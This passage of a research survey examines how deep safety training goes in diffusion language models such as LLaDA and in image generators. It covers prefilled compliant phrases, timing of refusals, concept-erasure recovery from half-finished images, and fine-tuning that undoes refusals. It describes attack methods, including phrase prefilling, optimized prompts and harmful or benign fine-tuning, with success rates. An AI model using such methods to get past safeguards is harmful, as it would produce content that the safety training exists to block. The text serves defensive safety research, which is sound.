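Most safety research on these models uses LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each training text $x_0$ of $L$ tokens, they draw a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, replace each token with a mask M with probability $t$, and train the network to predict the missing tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i=\mathrm{M}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\right]$$

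Here $x_t$ is the partly masked text, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ limits the sum to masked positions. On average $tL$ tokens are masked, so dividing by $t$ gives light and heavy masking the same total weight. The network predicts each masked token from the unmasked tokens on both sides of it. An autoregressive model always predicts the fiftieth token from the 49 before it, whereas LLaDA may predict it from the prompt alone or from a nearly complete answer.

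Nie and colleagues made the chat version by training the model with the same loss on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and answers, masking only the answers. They did no reinforcement learning.

To generate an answer of 128 tokens in 32 steps, the sampler starts with 128 masks. At each step the network predicts a token for every masked position at once. The sampler commits four of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, and turns the rest back into masks. LLaDA's developers call this "remasking", but as *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) explains, it applies only to newly predicted tokens, so the sampler never changes a token it has committed. The sampler can also divide the answer into blocks and finish each block before starting the next.

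### Divergence from the base model in three orders

In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) repeated Qi and colleagues' token-by-token comparison on LLaDA. They had the base model answer 150 harmful prompts, then revealed each answer one token at a time. At each step, they measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models' predictions for the next token to be revealed. They tested revealing the tokens from left to right, in order of confidence and in random order. In all three cases, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly.

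In the random order, the first tokens revealed can be anywhere in the answer, so their position cannot explain the fall. However, the model can see more of the harmful answer at each step. This fits Lyu and colleagues' account, that training barely alters predictions the context already determines, better than Bach and colleagues' account, which relies on position. Young's harm horizon cannot be the whole explanation either, because it concerns reinforcement learning, which LLaDA's chat version did not undergo.

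LLaDA's training may add to the early divergence, because Nie and colleagues padded short answers with end-of-text tokens and trained the model to predict them like any other token. A chat model about to give a short refusal would therefore predict end-of-text tokens over most of the blank answer, where the base model would predict ordinary words.

### A phrase fixed before the first step

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, measured when and where refusals form in two chat models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B, by recording the step and position at which "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction. Both words appeared within the first 8% of steps and near the start of the answer, so in normal use early steps still largely correspond to early positions.

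To separate them, Wang and colleagues wrote one of two phrases into the masked answer before denoising began, either an agreement to help followed by the introduction to a list of steps, or a short apology. The answers were 128 tokens long, and the phrase began at about token 1, 16, 32, 64 or 96. The table gives attack success rates on harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark for each starting position.

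| Model and phrase | No phrase | 1% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA chat, compliant phrase | 1.29% | 93.93% | 71.88% | 51.12% | 38.34% | 29.71% |
| Dream chat, compliant phrase | 1.92% | 74.12% | 31.63% | 20.45% | 5.11% | 5.11% |
| LLaDA base, apology | 86.26% | 7.67% | 16.61% | 35.14% | 35.46% | 41.85% |
| Dream base, apology | 66.45% | 10.86% | 24.60% | 35.78% | 48.56% | 60.38% |

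When the compliant phrase was placed three quarters of the way through the answer, LLaDA could still fill everything before it with a refusal. Some answers did open with a refusal, then turned harmful after the phrase. The apology had the opposite effect on LLaDA's base model, roughly halving its attack success rate even when placed just as late.

Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments affect safety wherever they appear in the answer, and that the effect is stronger at leading positions. LLaDA's results support this well, but Dream's support it mainly for the first quarter of the answer, since a compliant phrase at the halfway point raised the rate by only about three percentage points. The length limit may also cause some of the decline at later positions, because a phrase that begins at token 96 leaves fewer than 32 tokens for harmful instructions.

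### The fading effect of later commitments

The phrase was always in place before the first step, so the table varies position but not time. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues drew 100 prompts from ordinary and adversarial test sets and intervened at a single step. If "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction at any masked position, they filled in that word immediately. In the base models, very early interventions lowered the attack success rate, but the rate gradually returned to normal for interventions after step 8. In the chat models, the benefit was gone by around steps 16 to 32.

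This experiment intervenes only when the model is predicting a refusal word at the chosen step, so the weaker results at later steps may partly reflect fewer interventions. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by forcing "Sorry" into the first position of LLaDA's answer at various points in a 64-step run, whatever the model predicted. Earlier insertion again worked better, so timing matters even when the position stays the same.

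### Refusals predicted but not committed

Wang and colleagues also asked why chat models produce unsafe answers when no one intervenes. They listed the tokens that the chat model favored more than the base model did early in its responses to harmful prompts, then removed those that were also common in responses to coding prompts. They tracked the first 16 positions of each answer and recorded a refusal signal if a listed token was the top prediction at any of these positions at any step. They measured persistence as the longest run of steps before commitment in which the listed tokens' combined probability stayed above a small threshold.

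| Answers | With a refusal signal | With a refusal token committed | Mean persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98% | 4.1% | 7.41 steps |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.28 steps |
| Dream, unsafe | 96% | 2% | 4.86 steps |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.77 steps |

The gap between 98% and 4.1% probably overstates how close the unsafe answers came to being refusals. One listed token at a single step counts as a signal, and LLaDA's list includes ordinary words such as "but", "information" and "provide". The commitment rates are also partly a matter of definition, because an answer that contains a refusal is likely to be judged safe. The difference in how long the signals lasted is more informative, since the model gave refusal words some probability in unsafe answers, but for a much shorter time than in safe ones.

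A small part of LLaDA's safety depends on which of its predictions the sampler keeps. When Li and colleagues had the sampler keep predictions at random instead of by confidence, with the same model weights, the attack success rate on disguised harmful prompts fell from 23.95% to 20.65%. Accuracy on math problems also fell, from 74.68% to 63.91%.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), changes this rule only at the first eight positions during the first eight steps. It adds up the probability of the listed refusal tokens at position $i$, written $m^i_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and of ten compliant tokens such as "Sure" and "Step", written $m^i_{\mathrm{cmp}}$. It commits the likeliest refusal token if, for three steps in a row, one of the ten likeliest tokens is a refusal token and

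$$m^i_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\ge\tau \quad\text{and}\quad m^i_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)\ge m^i_{\mathrm{cmp}}(t)+\delta$$

For LLaDA the threshold $\tau$ is 0.00589 and the margin $\delta$ is 0.001, so a combined probability of less than 1% can be enough. The method makes at most two such commitments per answer.

On the HarmBench benchmark, RAEC lowered the attack success rate from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA and from 10.00% to 5.25% for Dream, and math accuracy barely changed. Against an attack that keeps revising its prompt, LLaDA's rate fell from 48% to 36%. RAEC therefore prevented about a fifth of LLaDA's unsafe answers in the first test and a quarter in the second. It should have prevented most of them if nearly every unsafe answer had contained a usable refusal. In the remaining cases, the signal may have been too weak or brief to trigger the rule, or the model may have continued with harmful text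 after the committed word.

### Whether the middle matters more

Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, conclude that the middle of an answer matters more for safety than its beginning. Like Wang and colleagues, they fixed phrases in the model's answers before denoising. They tested LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful questions, with the phrase at the first token or at token 40, 80, 120 or 160. Attacks succeeded more often as the phrase moved later, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiment they succeeded less often.

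The two experiments used different phrases. The extended version of *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) lists mostly general offers of help for the start, and transitions to the next step of a procedure for the middle. A transition implies that instructions come both before and after it, and the model can fill in both sides to match. Xie and colleagues' result therefore mixes the effect of position with the effect of wording. Wang and colleagues' experiment is a better test of position because it used the same phrase everywhere, although that phrase announces a list and so sounds most natural at the start. Testing each kind of phrase at every position would separate the two effects. In both experiments, a phrase in the middle could still lead LLaDA to give a harmful answer after it had begun to refuse.

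Someone who controls only the prompt has much less influence over the middle. When Xie and colleagues optimized prompts to make LLaDA produce a chosen phrase, they succeeded 33% of the time at the first token and 2% at the thirtieth. They attribute this to LLaDA writing roughly from left to right, although it can write in any order. In 128-token answers generated over 32 steps, the average position of newly committed tokens rose almost linearly with the step number, for both harmless and harmful prompts.

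Their training method, MOSA, takes advantage of this by placing a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens. Its reward compares a refusal sentence $s^+$ with a harmful continuation $s^-$, each at the starting position $k$ where the model finds it most likely:

$$R=\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta(y_{k+j}=s^+_j)-\max_k\sum_j\log p_\theta(y_{k+j}=s^-_j)$$

MOSA uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original version. Each refusal sentence ends with an end-of-sentence token, so a harmful opening has little room to continue. Xie and colleagues used MOSA to train a LoRA on 3,000 harmful questions and compared it with one trained the same way on the start of the answer. Across eight attacks on AdvBench questions, the attack success rate was 65.2% to 79.5% for the original model, 22.4% to 36.4% after training on the start, and 3.8% to 14.3% with MOSA. MOSA was least effective against attacks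 that hide the request in a complex story. Math accuracy fell from 69.8% to 68.3%, but math tests do not measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

MOSA's advantage does not show that the middle matters more than the start. LLaDA's chat model already tended to refuse at the start, so MOSA gave it a second place to refuse, while the comparison method reinforced refusal at the start.

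### Permanent tokens and revisable images

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that repeated denoising can itself make a model safer. Optimized prompts succeeded 16% of the time on LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% on the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. Fragments such as "Sure" sometimes appeared in early steps, but the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers also sampled outputs at each step and found that more of them contained a refusal phrase as denoising went on. Some of that trend may arise because a keyword check has more words to search as the answer fills in.

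LLaDA's standard sampler can drop a prediction it has not committed, or write a refusal around one it has, but it cannot replace a committed token. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) tracked positions whose internal state resembled harmful text when the sampler committed them. After 32 more steps, the internal state still resembled harmful text at 80% of these positions in successful attacks and 64% in failed ones.

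In *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace this permanence to the mathematics of masked diffusion, in which a token is either a mask or its final value. They designed a sampler that can turn committed tokens back into masks, and it works on models that are already trained. Repeating Wang, Shi and colleagues' phrase experiment with such a sampler would show how much of the phrase's influence depends on its permanence.

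Li and colleagues' defense offers some evidence that letting a model revise what it has already written helps. The defense checks the first block of text, remasks part of it if it looks unsafe, and bars the model from choosing the same tokens again. Against an attack that places harmful text around gaps for LLaDA to fill, the full defense lowered the success rate from 98.65% to 51.92%. With the remasking step removed, the defense lowered it only to 98.08%. The check requires a copy of the original request without the attacker's added text, which a deployed system may not have.

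In Stable Diffusion, each denoising step, including the last, can adjust every value in the compressed image, so no part of the image is fixed early the way a committed token is. LLaDA's results show that early commitments can shape safety without a strict left-to-right order, but LLaDA cannot change a token once it is committed. This difference depends on the kind of diffusion and not strictly on whether the output is text or an image, because some image generators also fill in masked tokens. Later steps in Stable Diffusion could in principle remove an unsafe figure that has begun to form, but finding out whether they do requires measurements on half-finished images.

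## Image generators that resume from a half-finished image

Lu and colleagues measured this with a partial-completion test. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps for an image of a concept. A copy of the model with that concept erased then runs the remaining steps on the unfinished latent. Of the tests on image generators, this is the closest to prefilling, where a chatbot has to continue an answer that someone else began.

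Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects, including a church, a parachute, a garbage truck and a golf ball, and on the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. ESD-x and ESD-u train the model to steer away from the concept. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula, and in this experiment it made the concept's name act like an empty prompt. RECE repeats that kind of edit for text embeddings that still bring the concept back. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them. The task-vector method trains a copy to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on 500 images of the concept, which makes the model worse at denoising them.

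The first three columns give the share of images in which a classifier found the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on images of concepts that the erasure should not have affected.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | After a 5-step start | After a 10-step start | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
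| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The classifier recognized the concept in 78.0% of the unedited model's images, so UCE's 62.1% is about four fifths of the practical maximum. STEREO never produced the concept from an ordinary prompt, but it did in a fifth of cases when it resumed from an image left unfinished after ten steps. It had been trained on adversarial text but not on unfinished images. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models, which resisted best in the situations they had been trained on.

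### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues explain these differences through their distinction between avoidance and removal. Bayes' rule offers a compact way to write it. The probability of an image $x$ given a prompt $c$ is

$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to generate that image at all. The second is how well the image fits the prompt, and classifier-free guidance amplifies it. Avoidance changes the second factor and leaves the first as it was, while removal lowers the first for images of the concept. A half-finished image of a church helps to distinguish avoidance from removal, because a model that still gives churches a high probability will tend to finish the church regardless of the prompt.

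By this test, UCE and ESD-x mostly avoid the concept and gradient ascent removes it, but the result for ESD-u is less clear. Lengthening the start from five steps to ten raised UCE's rate by 19 percentage points but ESD-u's by only 4, not much more than the reported standard deviation of about 3. The difference may come from the training targets. UCE makes the prompt neutral, whereas ESD reverses its effect, so the ESD-u model may steer the image away from a church that has begun to form. ESD-x has the same target as ESD-u but can change only the cross-attention layers.

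Avoidance and removal should also lead to different substitutes. Lu and colleagues gradually strengthened each erasure and tracked the average position of the images in the embedding space of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the original concept, often toward one consistent replacement. With both forms of ESD, the movement leveled off, and the images were as varied as those from an empty prompt. This evidence is weaker than the completion rates because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement.

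Another test by Lu and colleagues gives the model no picture to start from. It adds extra random noise after every denoising step, which lets the process reach images that its usual path would miss. For each prompt they made 24 images with different amounts of noise and kept the one closest to the erased concept. The concept appeared in 30.7% of the kept images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE, but in only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Much of the effect doesn't need the extra noise, since a standard sampler that adds some randomness at each step already brought the concept back in 20.4% of images for ESD-x, 13.0% for ESD-u and 16.9% for UCE. Picking the best of 24 probably accounts for part of the remaining gain. They also sketch a proof that noise makes recovery possible, but it shows only that the probability is above zero, which is true of almost any random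 sampler. In practice, an erased model can look much safer under a sampler that adds no noise than under one that does.

In the inpainting test, Lu and colleagues blanked out a central square covering about 19% of an image of the concept and had each erased model fill it in. The classifier recognized the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. Those rates mean little because the classifier saw the whole picture, four fifths of which was original. CLIP scores for the square alone are more useful, with a higher score meaning a closer match to the concept. They were 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. This ranking differs from that of the completion test, although standard deviations of around 3 make most of the gaps uncertain. The task-vector model, which rarely finished a half-denoised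 image of the concept, still repainted a recognizable *Starry Night*.

The three methods with the lowest completion rates also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, but that damage can't account for all of their resistance. After gradient ascent, the classifier still recognized unrelated concepts about half the time, whereas the model finished almost none of the erased ones. The damage would be expected if neighboring concepts share the weights that produce them. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that this entanglement limits unlearning in diffusion models, and it uses separate scores for how well a concept is erased and how well its neighbors survive.

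### How far the comparison with prefilling holds

An unfinished image can contain a good deal of the finished one, unlike a mild opening such as "Sure, here is", which contains almost none of the harmful answer that follows. *Concept Corrector* (2025), a method that looks for unwanted concepts in the picture during generation, makes its first check with 80% of the denoising schedule left. In a 50-step run, that is after the tenth step, the same point as the later handover in Lu and colleagues' test.

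Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (*Not All Steps Matter*, 2026) measured when a concept enters the image. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 30 steps on pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a nude woman", and recorded how much the cross-attention outputs differed at each step. For twelve kinds of object, half of the total difference had accumulated by step 6.3 on average, or about step 10 of 50. So by the later handover, the original model had already applied roughly half of the prompt's effect.

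UCE made the concept's name act like an empty prompt, so its model should finish an image much as the original would with no prompt. If so, UCE's 62.1% is close to the rate at which a ten-step start turns into the concept without further guidance from the text. ESD-u's 36.9% would then be a partial success, because its model kept many images from becoming the concept. One could check this by having the original model finish the same images with an empty prompt.

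The rates are also for mostly harmless concepts, namely churches, golf balls and painting styles, and Lu and colleagues say that ideas such as violence were outside the scope of their study. Harmful content may be easier to complete from the same starting point. Bandara and colleagues found that half of the signal for a group of twelve concepts, including nudity, gore and weapons, had arrived by step 4.2 of 30, or about step 7 of 50. Art styles took longest, reaching the halfway point only by step 8.7 of 30. The order was the same on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

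Prefilling is also a practical attack, but the partial-completion test is a diagnostic, because its unfinished image comes from the original model. Anyone who has that model could let it finish the image.

The comparison does hold in one important respect, because both tests put a model in a state that its safety training would normally keep it from reaching. Both also reveal a weakness in safety methods that looked thorough on ordinary prompts. Gradient ascent and task vectors show that image generators can avoid this weakness, much as training on late refusals showed for chatbots.

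### A divergence curve for denoising steps

The KL curve that Qi and colleagues measured token by token has a counterpart for denoising steps. Lu and colleagues print the update rule of DDIM, a common sampler, from which it can be derived:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon\right)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t z$$

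Here $t$ counts down toward the finished image, $\hat\epsilon$ is the model's noise prediction, $z$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it the sampler adds. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 0 when the latent is almost pure noise and near 1 when the image is almost finished.

Given $x_t$, the next latent follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Two models that receive the same $x_t$ and use the same sampler have the same variance, so their distributions differ only in their means. Collecting the terms that contain $\hat\epsilon$ shows that the means lie $b_t$ times as far apart as the noise predictions, up to sign, where

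$$b_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. For an erased model $\theta$ and the original $\theta^*$, this gives

$$D_t=w_t\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)\rVert_2^2,\qquad w_t=\frac{b_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

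The link between squared error and KL divergence is familiar in erasure research. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* that most methods train on a squared error between noise predictions and so implicitly minimize a KL divergence. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) also derives its loss from normally distributed steps. Because each step depends only on the latent before it, the values of $D_t$, averaged over one model's runs, add up to the divergence between the two models' entire generation processes. A language model's token-level divergences add up in the same way.

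If the sampler adds the standard amount of noise, $\sigma_t^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)$, the weight simplifies to

$$w_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\bar\alpha_t}{2\,\bar\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}$$

As an example, suppose the squared difference between the two noise predictions is 8 at an early step and 2 at a late one.

| Step | $\bar\alpha_t$ | $\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ | Weight $w_t$ | Squared difference | Divergence $D_t$ |
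|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.127 | 8 | 1.01 |
| Late | 0.950 | 0.970 | 0.351 | 2 | 0.70 |

The predictions differ four times as much at the early step, but the divergence is only 1.4 times as large, so a plot of raw differences would exaggerate how early the erasure acts. The weight $w_t$ also depends on the sampler. It grows without limit as $\sigma_t$ shrinks to zero, so only the raw differences are usable for a sampler with no randomness.

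Qi and colleagues measured divergence along harmful answers, so the matching measurement for images should take $x_t$ from the original model's runs on the erased concept. A curve that started high and soon fell close to zero would be the image version of shallow safety. Lu and colleagues had the models needed to plot this curve, but they compared only finished images.

ESD's training target, $e_0-\eta(e_c-e_0)$, allows a prediction. Subtracting $e_c$, the original model's own prompted prediction, leaves $-(1+\eta)(e_c-e_0)$. If training reached its target exactly, the curve would therefore be

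$$D_t=w_t\,(1+\eta)^2\,\lVert e_c-e_0\rVert_2^2$$

For a method that maps the concept to the empty prompt, the factor $(1+\eta)^2$ drops out. Classifier-free guidance multiplies the whole curve by the square of the guidance scale without changing its shape. In each case, the divergence is largest where the prompt's weighted effect was originally largest.

Park and Park (2025), in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, measured the squared gap between prompted and unprompted predictions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found that it peaks early. The gap typically reached its first low point around noise level 761, on a scale that runs from 1,000 for pure noise down to 0, or about a quarter of the way through generation. They used prompts whose training images the model had memorized, which may produce an unusually strong early gap, and they did not apply the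 weight $w_t$. The measurement makes an early peak likely for erased models, but such a peak could arise simply because the prompt has less left to do later in generation, whereas in a chatbot it reflects where safety training changed the model. A low value late in the run would be evidence of shallow erasure only if the model also went on to finish drawing the concept.

### Erasure aimed at particular steps

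Bandara and colleagues also changed which steps an intervention covers. During generation they removed from the cross-attention weights the directions most closely tied to nudity, without any training, and used adversarial prompts from a benchmark called P4D. Limiting the removal to part of the 30-step run gave these attack success rates:

| Steps with the concept suppressed | Attack success rate |
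|---|---|
| None | 69.76% |
| 0–5 | 37.85% |
| 5–10 | 57.64% |
| 10–20 | 63.18% |
| 20–30 | 67.43% |
| All | 18.54% |

This is almost the partial-completion test in reverse, because the run begins with the concept suppressed and the unmodified model finishes it. The early steps matter most, yet more than half of the attacks that worked without suppression still worked after a suppressed start. The model still uses the prompt at every step and can introduce the concept later. A safe opening had a much stronger effect on text, where a forced apology prevented nearly all of the base Llama-2 model's harmful answers. The comparison is rough, because suppression was incomplete even when it covered the whole run. Still, extending suppression to the later steps roughly halved the number of attacks that still worked, which suggests that the early steps alone don't settle the outcome.

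The same group then matched the strength of suppression to the strength of the concept's signal at each step. They prove that, for a given amount of removal, this schedule does the least damage to the rest of the image, provided that the unrelated part of the signal stays about constant over time. The schedule lowered the attack success rate further, to 10.93%, and restored most of the image quality lost under uniform suppression. The proof explains the better quality but not the better removal, since at every step the new method suppresses only part of what the uniform version does. *Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* adapts to the image more directly. It uses the model's noise predictions to estimate how present the concept is at each step, and steers accordingly.

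These methods leave the weights unchanged between runs, but several others train on selected steps. *SPARE* (2026) finds the steps by swapping the prompt partway through generation, and reports that the decisive steps differ between concepts. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that each concept depends on a narrow set of critical steps. They select these steps with a classifier built from the diffusion model itself and add a separate loss to preserve the early steps.

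Training can also focus on the early steps of generation. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first edits the cross-attention layers so that a malicious prompt acts like a similar safe one. It then runs the original model on malicious prompts, saves the unfinished images from the first half of each run, and trains the edited model on them. The loss pulls the edited model's noise prediction toward what the original would predict for a safe prompt and away from an amplified unsafe prediction. This second stage changes only layers that process the image, so that the correction depends less on the wording of the prompt. Because the training images resemble those in the partial-completion test, a model trained this way should do better on that test than one trained only on its own images.

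Researchers don't yet agree that the early steps are the best ones to train. Bandara and colleagues' comparison on P4D includes a method that leaves the early steps alone and reverses the guidance from the middle of the run onward. It lowered the attack success rate to 32.46%, compared with 50.24% for ESD and 17.68% for SDErasure. The methods differ in more than their choice of steps, so the figures don't isolate the effect of that choice, but they show that erasure can work without changing the early steps.

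Park and Park studied a different goal, making a model forget individual training images, and their experiments suggest why the answer may vary. On a small two-dimensional example, training on the last steps alone degraded quality without causing forgetting. The middle steps mattered most for removing a particular training example, and the early ones for removing the influence of a prompt. According to estimates they collected from other studies, an image settles on a broad class between noise levels 800 and 500. Lu and colleagues' five-step handover comes earlier, at around 900, and UCE's model still finished 42.7% of those images as the erased concept. An unfinished image can evidently make a concept more likely before a class is clearly visible in it, perhaps because strong guidance makes the image settle sooner than estimated.

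### Image generators that write in tokens

Some image generators produce a sequence of tokens, as chatbots do. Each token stands for a small patch of the picture, and a table called a codebook translates it into visual features. The probability of an image is the product of its next-token probabilities, so researchers could apply both prefilling and the token-level KL curve without any conversion.

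Token order has a different meaning in images than in text. In the common row-by-row order, the first tokens cover the top of the picture, which may show nothing but sky. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) notes that most tokens in an image don't carry the unwanted concept. It also reports that when an unmodified generator continues the early part of a harmful image, it keeps reinforcing the harmful content if the harmful prompt is still in place, but tends to drift toward neutral content if the prompt is empty, even though harmful structure is already there. If this tendency is strong, an image prefix commits the model less than a harmful opening commits a chatbot, and the prompt remains important throughout. The paper gives no rate for this observation, so it can't be compared with UCE's 62.1%.

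Their erasure method carries ESD's target over to tokens. The original model first generates a harmful image. At every position it then makes two predictions for the next token, one with the harmful prompt and one without, both based on the same preceding image tokens. If $z_c$ and $z_0$ are the resulting logits, the target for the model in training is

$$z_{\text{target}}=z_0-\eta\,(z_c-z_0)$$

Training minimizes the KL divergence from the target's probabilities to the model's, averaged over all positions in the image. Shakibania and colleagues match whole distributions instead of single target tokens because many different tokens can produce almost the same patch. The two predictions had to share the same preceding tokens. When they came from separately generated images, training ruined picture quality long before it erased the test concept, a Coca-Cola logo. Full-sequence updates took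 effect within 20 training steps, whereas updates at single positions had erased nothing after 40.

On Liquid, one of three generators tested, this reduced the rate of nudity on a benchmark of adversarial prompts from 91.58% to 3.15%. The loss is applied at every position, but only in images that the original model generated from the harmful prompt. Low rates on adversarial prompts don't show how the erased model would continue a partial harmful image from another source. A direct counterpart to prefilling a language model's response would be to give the erased model the first part of such an image, with and without the harmful prompt.

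*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) changes the codebook instead. It compares the visual features of paired harmful and safe images, finds the main directions in which they differ, and removes those directions from the codebook. A second stage restores image quality using only changes that avoid them. The network that chooses the tokens keeps its original weights, so putting the original codebook back would presumably let the model produce harmful images again. That makes the safety shallow, even though the change affects every token the model produces.

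## Fine-tuning that undoes safety training

Unlike prefilling and partial completion, which only put a model in an unusual state, fine-tuning changes its weights. People routinely fine-tune chatbots for a company's task or image generators for a new drawing style. Fine-tuning on harmful data can weaken safety training, but so can fine-tuning on benign data, which screening for harmful content does not catch.

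### Language models: the first few steps

An earlier paper with Qi as first author showed in 2023 that training a chatbot on a few harmful examples removed its refusals at negligible cost, and that training on ordinary data could also weaken them. One attack used only ten examples, in which the model called itself absolutely obedient and began its answers by agreeing. Kim and colleagues recount that other researchers then weakened GPT-4's safeguards through fine-tuning.

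In 2024 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per step. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, when the model had seen each example about four times. At every token position, they recorded the loss, the size of its gradient, and the KL divergence between the model in training and the original chat model. All three were largest at the first few tokens.

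The gradient formula for two tokens predicts this, because the chat model assigns a much lower probability to a compliant opening than to the words that follow it. After six steps of harmful training, the chat model was more compliant than the pretrained Llama-2-7B it came from, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions.

Fine-tuning on benign data did less damage, and most of it occurred in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues trained the model for more than 600 steps on each of two tasks, writing database queries and summarizing chats. The attack success rate rose to 13.6% and 22.1% after ten steps, and to 14.9% and 25.5% by the end. Gradients were again largest at the first tokens, but for a different reason. The chat model had learned to open helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the answers in the new data lacked. The large updates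 that removed these openings may also have disturbed the openings of refusals.

Another of their experiments supports that explanation. They raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps instead of starting at the full rate. The table gives attack success rates after training.

| Fine-tuning data | Normal start | Gradual start |
|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% |
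| School math problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| 100 harmful pairs | 88.9% | 89.4% |

The gradual start removed most of the damage from benign data and did not hurt performance on the new tasks. It did not reduce the damage from the harmful pairs, which keep making the openings more compliant however gradually training starts. On Gemma's chat version, the three benign tasks raised the rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. But Qi and colleagues trained Gemma at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the small increase may be due more to the training than to the model.

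### Image generators: nudity after Pokémon

Kim and colleagues looked for the same effect in images. They used ESD to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on captioned pictures of Pokémon, which contain no people. They ran each stage either on all the weights or through a LoRA. The table gives the share of images that a NudeNet classifier called unsafe. For the unedited model, the share was 73.58%.

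| Erasure | Fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.20% | 13.6% |
| All weights | LoRA | 9.20% | 8.92% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90% | 20.02% |

The last two rows share a fine-tuning method, so the gap between them comes from how the erasure was done. Kim and colleagues suggest that the LoRA erasure was easier to reverse because it removed nudity more aggressively. The LoRA erasure also used a learning rate ten times higher than the full-weight version, so low rank may not be the cause. The small drop in the middle row is within the classifier's error.

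The comparison is less clear on a wider set of prompts, many of them explicit. The next table covers two more sets of training pictures, one from the cartoon *Naruto* and one from Danbooru, an illustration site. The researchers checked the Danbooru pictures for nudity, but some are suggestive. SDD is an erasure method that trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. Each figure is the share of generated images that show exposed body parts.

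| Model | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.5% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 52.5% |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5% | 12.0% | 14.0% | 25.3% |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |
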